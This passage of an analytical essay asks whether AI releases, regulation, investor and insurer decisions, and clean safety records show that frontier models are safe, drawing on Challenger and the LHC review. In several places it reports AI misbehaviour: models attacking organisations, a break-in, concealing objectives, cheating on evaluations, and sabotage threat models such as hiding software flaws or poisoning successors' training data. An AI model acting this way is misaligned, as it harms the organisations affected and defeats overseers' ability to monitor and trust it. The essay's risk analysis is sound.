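Much of the reassurance is therefore lost because the public doesn't know the review's rules, rather than its results. Officials could publish which dangers they test for, and who can refuse a release and on what grounds, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

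A government might also find a serious danger and approve the model anyway, because it wants its own country to have the technology first. RANE warned in June that the new restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory, and officials who share that worry have a reason to accept more risk. In that case the tests would have found the danger, but the government's standard for acceptable risk would differ from that of many of the people exposed to it.

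### European officials start with the developer's documents

Under the European Union's published rules, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If it earned that much every quarter for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

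However, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so a model can be on sale across Europe before any official has tested it. The office normally begins with the developer's own documents. It can evaluate a model directly if these documents are insufficient or if its scientific panel raises an alert, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

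Developers can comply with the law by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then assesses each model before release, decides whether the model meets the criteria and reports to the AI Office. This improves on a private decision because officials can question the reasoning and punish a company that misleads them, but the developer still makes the first judgment by a standard it chose.

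Officials' ability to challenge that judgment depends partly on how many experts they have. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that staff spent so much time on urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office may have grown since.

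### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also requires evaluation by outsiders who don't depend on the developer, financially or otherwise. But a developer can skip this if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer also doesn't have to publish even a summary of its risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

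The exemption makes sense for small updates because qualified evaluators are scarce, and repeating every test after a minor change would keep them from studying models that are really new. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors shouldn't qualify, so the exemption ought not to apply where new dangers are most likely.

Developers judge similarity by comparing benchmark scores and features such as the models' architecture. They usually have enough information to do this only for their own models. As with medical devices cleared by equivalence, any danger the first assessment missed can go unexamined in the next model.

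Two models with similar benchmark scores may also behave differently. In the test that Anthropic built after the Irregular incidents, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. An equally large change for the worse might not show up in a comparison of benchmark scores. The Code defines a similar model partly by its propensities, or how it tends to behave, but the developer can compare only the propensities it knows about. Anthropic learned of the one measured in this test only after its models had attacked real organisations.

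### Three state laws and one outside audit

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main terms.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
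| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Similar to the other two |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

A model released in December 2026 has therefore gone through no audit required by state law. California requires its developer to publish a framework, but as Stelling and colleagues' scores show, such a framework can leave out a great deal. The Illinois audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an auditor who checks only whether the company followed it will miss any danger it omits.

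The penalties differ greatly from Europe's. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so a fine would influence the company mainly through bad publicity.

### What did Anthropic tell its investors?

Anthropic warned investors at length before they bought its shares in November. Its October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make it less able to measure how well aligned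 they are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes a further admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could hurt the buyers' investment, so Anthropic presents even a catastrophe as a business problem. For example, it warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". This framing doesn't mean that Anthropic cares only about its revenue.

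Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called these the wildest risk factors ever to appear in such a filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had downplayed the danger quite a lot. Either way, the people who bought the shares had received written notice of a possible catastrophe, so their purchases can't show that they had investigated and found nothing to worry about.

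*Due diligence*, the research investors do before they buy, covers business questions well. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic on its reliance on particular suppliers and on its governance, including whether the founders would keep control. Those questions are reasonable for a company that has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. But an investor who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon must rely mostly on Anthropic's own reports and the few outside reviews of them, so the decision to buy adds little evidence beyond those sources.

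Investors also have little power to stop a release. If one investor declines the shares, another will probably buy them, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special class of stock. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an early version of the filing that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. If shareholders put pressure on the company, it may be to spend less on safety.

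### How a sound investment can carry an unacceptable risk

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, because limited liability protects them from the company's debts. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into an AI developer. It estimates a 98% chance that the stake will grow to $150 million and a 2% chance that a disaster will make it worthless. The stake is worth $147 million on average, so the investment is good for the fund.

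Suppose the disaster would cost the public $5 trillion. The expected harm is 2% of that, or $100 billion. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, the expected harm rises to $1 trillion, but the fund's stake is still worth $147 million on average. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its size no longer matters to someone who considers only the shares. So a high share price may be evidence that investors think a disaster is unlikely, but it is hardly any evidence that a disaster would be mild.

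A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would also lose on its other holdings if things went wrong, and its members might be among the victims. But it can't protect them just by refusing the developer's shares, since the developer would raise the money elsewhere.

### Which insurers are pulling back, and which are not?

An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it has more reason than a shareholder to imagine disasters. Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked US state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI from upcoming policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. The companies seeking exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG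 and W.R. Berkley, whose proposed wording would rule out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of a policy's limit.

A few firms have moved the other way. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Two start-ups also offer cover, Armilla up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after doing its own independent evaluation. Because Munich Re would lose money if its evaluation were wrong, an onlooker has good reason to treat its decision as evidence about that tool, but not about whether the underlying model could help someone plan an attack.

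Developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount to settle claims over pirated books, and that its insurance did not cover the full settlement.

Most existing insurance cover for AI doesn't reflect any decision about AI. In July AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent" coverage, under policies whose prices don't account for them. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap. But if the estimate is even roughly right, businesses insured against their AI's mistakes are usually covered because insurers didn't think to exclude those mistakes.

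### What does a refusal to insure show?

Insurers may refuse a risk because they can't price it or couldn't survive the worst case, even if the average loss would be modest, so a refusal to cover AI doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. According to CSIS, generative AI fails the industry's usual test of insurability partly because the maximum loss is too large and partly because insurers can't see how their customers use it.

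An example shows why the maximum loss matters. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It should expect to pay out $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay out more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose that all the customers use the same AI model, and that one defect would hit them all at once. The average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of 100. It might refuse to insure these customers, even though each one is as risky as before.

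Some technologies have gone ahead even though insurers refused to cover them fully. In the 1950s insurers would not fully insure nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay, so in 1957 Congress created a federal backstop. Anyone who later inferred that reactors were running, so they must be insured, and so they must be safe, would have missed that the insurance depended on the government covering risk that insurers had refused.

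An insurer's refusal shows that people whose job is to estimate losses don't think they have enough evidence to do it. Restricted releases leave them with even less. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that when insurers can't examine a model, they have to "price uncertainty rather than risk". So an onlooker who assumed that the insurers must have checked would be mistaken.

An insurer's refusal doesn't stop a developer either. An oil tanker without liability insurance can't dock at most major ports, which gives marine insurers something close to a veto. Frontier AI developers face no comparable rule, although Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require them to carry liability insurance. Anthropic told its investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and it has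 since released another frontier model.

Compulsory insurance might not produce careful checks either. In a 2025 study of insurance against cyberattacks, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers more secure. Whatever the rules, insurers have no financial reason to consider the possibility that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

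## Does it help that nothing catastrophic has happened so far?

Insurers estimate most risks from past losses, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to learn from. Many people find that reassuring. They reason that capable institutions have released one powerful model after another without disaster, so the next release is probably safe too. Geer (2015) describes the same argument in computer security, where members of the public tell worried experts that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

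Unlike the decision to go ahead, a good record is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment or honesty. Its value depends on how many chances the danger has had to appear and whether anyone would have noticed. NASA misjudged the value of the space shuttle's record.

### Twenty-four successful flights

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttles had completed 24 earlier flights without losing a crew. The accident began at a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where a pair of rubber O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping.

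The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977. In a test that year by Thiokol, which built the boosters, pressure bent a joint open instead of closing it. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but the basic design stayed. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the joint's sealing rings in flight, but it did on the second mission.

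| Flight | What happened to the rings | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into one ring | The review before the next flight did not consider it |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints | They calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test, and accepted the risk |
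| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first ring in several joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas damaged the backup ring too | NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for six flights in a row |

The April damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA and Thiokol's explanation was that a pressure test before launch had been too gentle to reveal a faulty seal. They raised the pressure, although they knew the test could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings and so let hot gas through. As the test pressure rose in stages, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

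### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the O-rings had flown. According to testimony to the Commission, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to discuss it. One of them asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection.

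Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, partly because damaged seals had held on earlier flights. The most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

The flight record contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights could have helped to show the danger. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

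### How much could 24 flights prove?

Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The clean record could hardly distinguish between these estimates. If each flight independently has a chance *p* of disaster, then:

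P(no disaster in *n* flights) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and a 99.98% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as probable if the managers were right.

A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Setting the probability above to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, if they have treated more than 30 patients. For 24 flights the exact limit is 11.7%, close to the rule's 12.5%. NASA would have needed about 300,000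 flights without a loss to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, which would have taken over 33,000 years at its 1985 pace of nine flights a year.

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, so it isn't a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the risk, on the principle that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

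NASA could also have used the record of earlier rockets. Feynman cites a study of nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Counting that record as 25 flights with one failure, then adding the shuttle's 24 successes, gives one failure in 49 flights, or about 2%. How much weight to give the earlier flights is a matter of judgment, and mature rockets do better than new ones, but the result is far closer to the engineers' figure than to the managers'. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1.5%.

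NASA later concluded that the early flights had been even more dangerous. According to a news report reproduced by the space history site collectSPACE, the agency's retrospective analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. On those figures, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 7%, so NASA had been lucky. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents had exposed those causes.

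These calculations also assume that the next flight resembles the previous ones. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier launch, so no earlier flight had tested them at that temperature.

### When a near miss starts to look normal

Feynman thought that NASA had both misread and overrated its successes. On one flight, gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". He compared it to a new bridge that cracks under its expected load. Even if the crack goes only a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, because the beam should not crack at all. He added that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

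The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process at NASA the *normalization of deviance*. Each time a departure from what people expected turns out to be harmless, they come to expect it and treat it as normal. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan explains that she began by looking for misconduct, but found in NASA's records that the supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the Challenger disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that flying was safe.

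Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that the word "mistake" hides the choices people made. NASA picked Thiokol's boosters although Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design, and nobody told the Challenger crew about the engineers' warnings. Allinson also cites senior managers' testimony that they would have stopped the launch if they had known the engineers opposed it.

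Allinson has a good case that individuals could have prevented the disaster. NASA's selection officials, for example, had decided that Thiokol's lower costs outweighed the technical criticisms. But Vaughan's account should worry an onlooker more. If sincere people can follow the rules and still persuade themselves to take a disastrous risk, neither their sincerity nor their compliance shows that the risk is acceptable.

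The pattern repeated in 2003, when insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but this time the damage destroyed Columbia on its return and killed another seven people. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a woman at a NASA lunch later told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

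Success doesn't always lower standards. Feynman praised the shuttle's software checks, in which an independent group looked for faults as if it were a customer and treated any error as very serious. But managers had suggested cutting back even these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

### What do quiet weeks show about an AI model?

AI evaluators also use a clean record as evidence. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that it would have been less confident in its favourable verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

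This was a reasonable use of the evidence. The record came from the same model METR was assessing, and the public had been using it for many kinds of work. Users try things no evaluator has thought of, and someone who got a model to do something spectacular would probably tell others. If Opus 4.6 had often caused obvious harm in ordinary use, people would probably have noticed within weeks.

The same few weeks are much weaker evidence about other dangers. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. The table shows how far a period without incidents should lower that estimate, using made-up chances that the flaw would have become apparent by then.

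| Type of flaw | Chance that it would have shown by now | Probability of the flaw after a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Causes obvious harm in everyday use | 90% | 2% |
| Causes harm only in unusual situations | 30% | 15% |
| Causes harm only years later, or in uses nobody has tried | 1% | 20% |

Several of the dangers in METR's review would be slow to appear. A model might hide flaws in software to help a future model misbehave, or tamper with the data that developers use to train its successors. A few weeks without a visible incident provide almost no evidence about whether either has happened.

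Rare failures are also hard to rule out at the scale people use AI. If a model completes 10 million conversations without a certain kind of harm, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate at no more than 3 in 10 million. But that rate still allows 300 cases in the next billion conversations. A model might also misbehave so rarely that tests never catch it. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could deliberately misbehave this rarely. The model did poorly, but Anthropic had no confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

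A clean record covers only what people have looked at. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearer 100%. If reviewers check a random tenth of the activity and find no incidents, the upper limit they can put on the incident rate is ten times as high as if they had checked all of it and found none. When METR wrote its review, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the model's wider record was less clean than it looked.

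One model's record also doesn't automatically carry over to the next. METR thought that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. When METR measured how long a task each model could complete, it found cheating in five runs by Opus 4.5 and 19 by Opus 4.6, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. A more capable model may also be able to do harm that its predecessors could not have done if they had tried. In that case, their records are no more evidence that it is safe than the shuttle's launches in warm weather were evidence that it was safe to launch in the cold.

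### When the first failure is the last

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and aviation owes much of its safety to investigating crashes. People can't learn from a catastrophe in this way if it kills everyone or does irreversible damage, and until it happens, the record shows no catastrophes. Suppose that each major AI release carries an independent 1% chance of such a catastrophe. The world would have a 79% chance of getting through 24 releases without one, and people would probably find that record reassuring. But the chance of catastrophe over the next 50 releases would be about 40%.

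For dangers of this kind, lesser incidents are the main warnings anyone will get, so onlookers should watch how organisations respond to them. Anthropic responded to the 2026 break-ins by correcting its first account, which was more reassuring, and building a new test. NASA and Thiokol responded to seal damage mostly by raising the amount they would tolerate. Anthropic also moved to a much higher threshold for automated AI research just as its models neared the old one, which looks more like what NASA did. The company may have had good reasons, but NASA and Thiokol also had technical arguments each time they accepted more damage. Onlookers should ask what new evidence justified the higher threshold and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

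## When is it reasonable to rely on the fact that others went ahead?

Nobody has time to look for evidence about every risk they run. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* by noting that he believed many things without having evidence for them himself. Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to gather all the evidence alone. Scientists depend on others too. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He concluded that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself, because amateurs who work everything out alone end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

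People who rely on their own judgment often end up worse off. The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the accounts of 66,465 US households that traded shares through a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The shares they picked did no better than average, and trading costs took much of their return.

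So distrusting everyone isn't safe either. But an outsider who defers still has to choose between what experts believe and what organisations do.

### Experts' beliefs and companies' decisions

Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The philosopher David Christensen used this example in 2007 to argue that each should take the other's answer as seriously as their own. Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, argued more broadly in a 2017 essay on epistemic modesty that people should generally adopt the collective view of the relevant experts, and give their own opinion no extra weight just because it is theirs.

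This advice doesn't support the inference for AI. A modest outsider would look up what experts think. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, some heads of AI companies put it higher, and neither figure is close to zero. Someone who concludes from the companies' conduct that the danger is negligible therefore disagrees with most experts, including some who run those companies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, asks in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* when we should expect institutions to get things right. He trusts the price of a heavily traded share because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by correcting it. He trusts a central bank less because its officials gain little personally from choosing the right policy. He thinks a mistake can persist even when somebody knows better, either because the people in charge don't benefit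 from fixing it, because they can't tell who has the right information, or because nobody can improve matters alone.

All three could apply to frontier AI. Shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, outsiders can't see most test results, and a developer that stops alone may fall behind. Nobody can profit from correcting a reckless release the way traders profit from correcting a share price, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

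This way of thinking is easy to abuse, because anyone can make up a story about why an institution they dislike has bad incentives. Yudkowsky's main example is also less decisive than it first looked. He sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and growth picked up after a new governor changed course in 2013, but Japan's later growth was modest. Yudkowsky expects a person to improve substantially on civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime. He is more hopeful that outsiders can pick the better side when experts already disagree.

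Bad incentives make an institution's decision weak evidence about whether a risk is acceptable, but they don't show that the decision was wrong. Someone who stops treating releases as a sign of safety should rely on their other evidence, rather than conclude that the models are dangerous.

### How can a novice choose between experts?

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

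- how well each expert argues and answers the other side
- how many other experts agree
- what credentials each has, and how others in the field rate them
- what interests might bias them
- how often they have been right before

Goldman warned against judging a claim just by how many people agree with it. If a guru's followers accept whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Goldman thought track records were especially useful, because a novice can sometimes check them directly. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast, but can go outside on the day and see whether the eclipse happens.

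Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, though experts can build one on smaller questions, such as how quickly models improve. It is easier to assess what a developer stands to gain from its claims. A developer's admission that its model might be dangerous usually deserves more weight than its assurance that the model is safe, because the assurance helps sales. But a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is.

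*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices are unlikely to settle a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified view. Even if that is right, a novice can still see that experts are divided, which is a reason not to treat the risk as settled.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People rely on silence as well as on what experts say. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* lists five conditions that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg set for trusting the thought "if that were true I would have heard about it by now". There must be a source that would look into the matter, and it must reliably find and report such things. Enough time must have passed for the news to come out. The source must have stayed silent, and the listener must be someone the news would have reached.

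All five usually hold for a large plane crash in a country with a free press, but they can fail badly for AI. The first of Anthropic's 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for about six months, so the silence during that time was no evidence that the tests were going well.

*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) extends Goldberg's idea to objections. A layperson may reason that if an objection to the experts' view were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This works if experts would address a serious objection, if a good one would change their minds, and if the public would hear about the change. Levy limits the argument to broad claims that matter to the public, because the news media wouldn't report a tiny revision to a climate estimate. He also concedes that people may feel just as justified in dismissing objections when the science is bad and the objections are good.

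His argument is about scientists whose conclusions circulate freely. A developer's staff can change their minds about a model without anyone outside the company finding out, so his third requirement is often not met for frontier AI.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Relying on a check is more reasonable in the case of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because the people who went ahead published their reasons and let critics challenge those reasons. CERN, a European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the LHC, a 27-kilometre ring, to smash protons together at record energies. Some people feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a particle that might convert ordinary matter into an ultra-dense lump. Cartlidge (2010) reports in *Law and the end of the world* that people telephoned CERN in tears, begging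 researchers not to switch on the machine.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) recounts how the argument that black holes posed no danger changed several times.

| Year | Why physicists thought black holes posed no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one | In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions |
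| 2003 | A tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory called it an open question whether real black holes do this |
| 2008 | Cosmic rays have already run the experiment, and the stars are still there | CERN went ahead |

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some of which hit the Earth with far more energy than the LHC can produce. The figures in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) imply that about 250,000 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent of the LHC's energy strike the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole research programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

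NASA had only 24 safe shuttle flights to reason from before the Challenger accident. By the 3/*n* rule, the Earth's record would put the risk from the entire LHC programme at no more than about 3 in 100,000, and the Sun's record would put it at no more than about 3 in a billion.

But as with Challenger's cold launch, the past trials differed from the new one. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose paper supplied the details of the 2008 argument, therefore considered a worst case in which black holes form, never evaporate and carry no electric charge to slow them down.

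In this worst case, the danger depends on how many dimensions space-time has. With seven or more, the black hole would need billions of years to do any harm, but with five it might need only 300,000. Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to trap the black holes that cosmic rays would make, and found eight suitable white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them in those stars too, and the stars would have disappeared long ago.

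CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists, then reviewed the work. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined it in detail, and CERN reported that the committee unanimously agreed with their findings. The papers also appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

### What did the collider's critics find?

Johnson's most serious complaint is about the independence of the 2008 review. Four of the five physicists who wrote it worked at CERN. The fifth was at an institute in Moscow, although Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), notes that the first version of the review listed him as a CERN physicist too. Mangano was one of the five, so he helped judge his own paper. Complete outsiders would have been hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists go to CERN for their research.

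Repeated expert review can miss a mistake. In 2007, an LHC magnet unit built by the American laboratory Fermilab exploded during a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed.

The wording also became more confident as the conclusion moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In the review based on their paper, this became "no conceivable danger". CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the committee's verdict, described the evidence as excluding "any possibility" of danger from black holes. All three statements rested on essentially the same calculations.

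The stopping condition also looks weak. John Ellis, one of the review's five authors, told Cartlidge that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument could always be used to answer the latest worry. This is no criticism of the reviews if he was right about the physics, but a review whose result is certain in advance can't stop anything, so the decision to switch on the LHC added no evidence to the published argument.

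Lawsuits didn't supply the missing check. The US appeals court ruling reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) found that the plaintiff had shown no "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the LHC. CERN was not a party to the case. The judges had not weighed the physics, so an onlooker would have been wrong to count the dismissal as another approval.

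The review is trustworthy because any physicist could have checked the calculations, so nobody has to trust CERN to use it. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, posted a critique seven weeks after the Giddings and Mangano paper appeared. He argued, among other things, that very small black holes might slip through white dwarfs, and he suggested raising the LHC's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano published a reply within 19 days, before the LHC started. They didn't answer all his points, but most physicists were satisfied.

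### When the argument itself might be wrong

A published argument can still contain a mistake that everyone has missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

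Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. An influential analysis for an earlier US collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk of less than 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. That collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety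 than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the planet's destruction.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

One reasonable reply draws on the layered case that Giddings and Mangano built. If the argument from white dwarfs failed completely, a disaster would still require, according to CERN's committee, that gravity become strong at the LHC's energies, that black holes not decay, and that the process that removes their electric charge work anyway. Even if each of these independently had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be only 0.1%, which is within the limit. This calculation leaves out dangers nobody has thought of,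 but it shows why several separate arguments are much better than one. Ord and colleagues themselves praised the layered approach.

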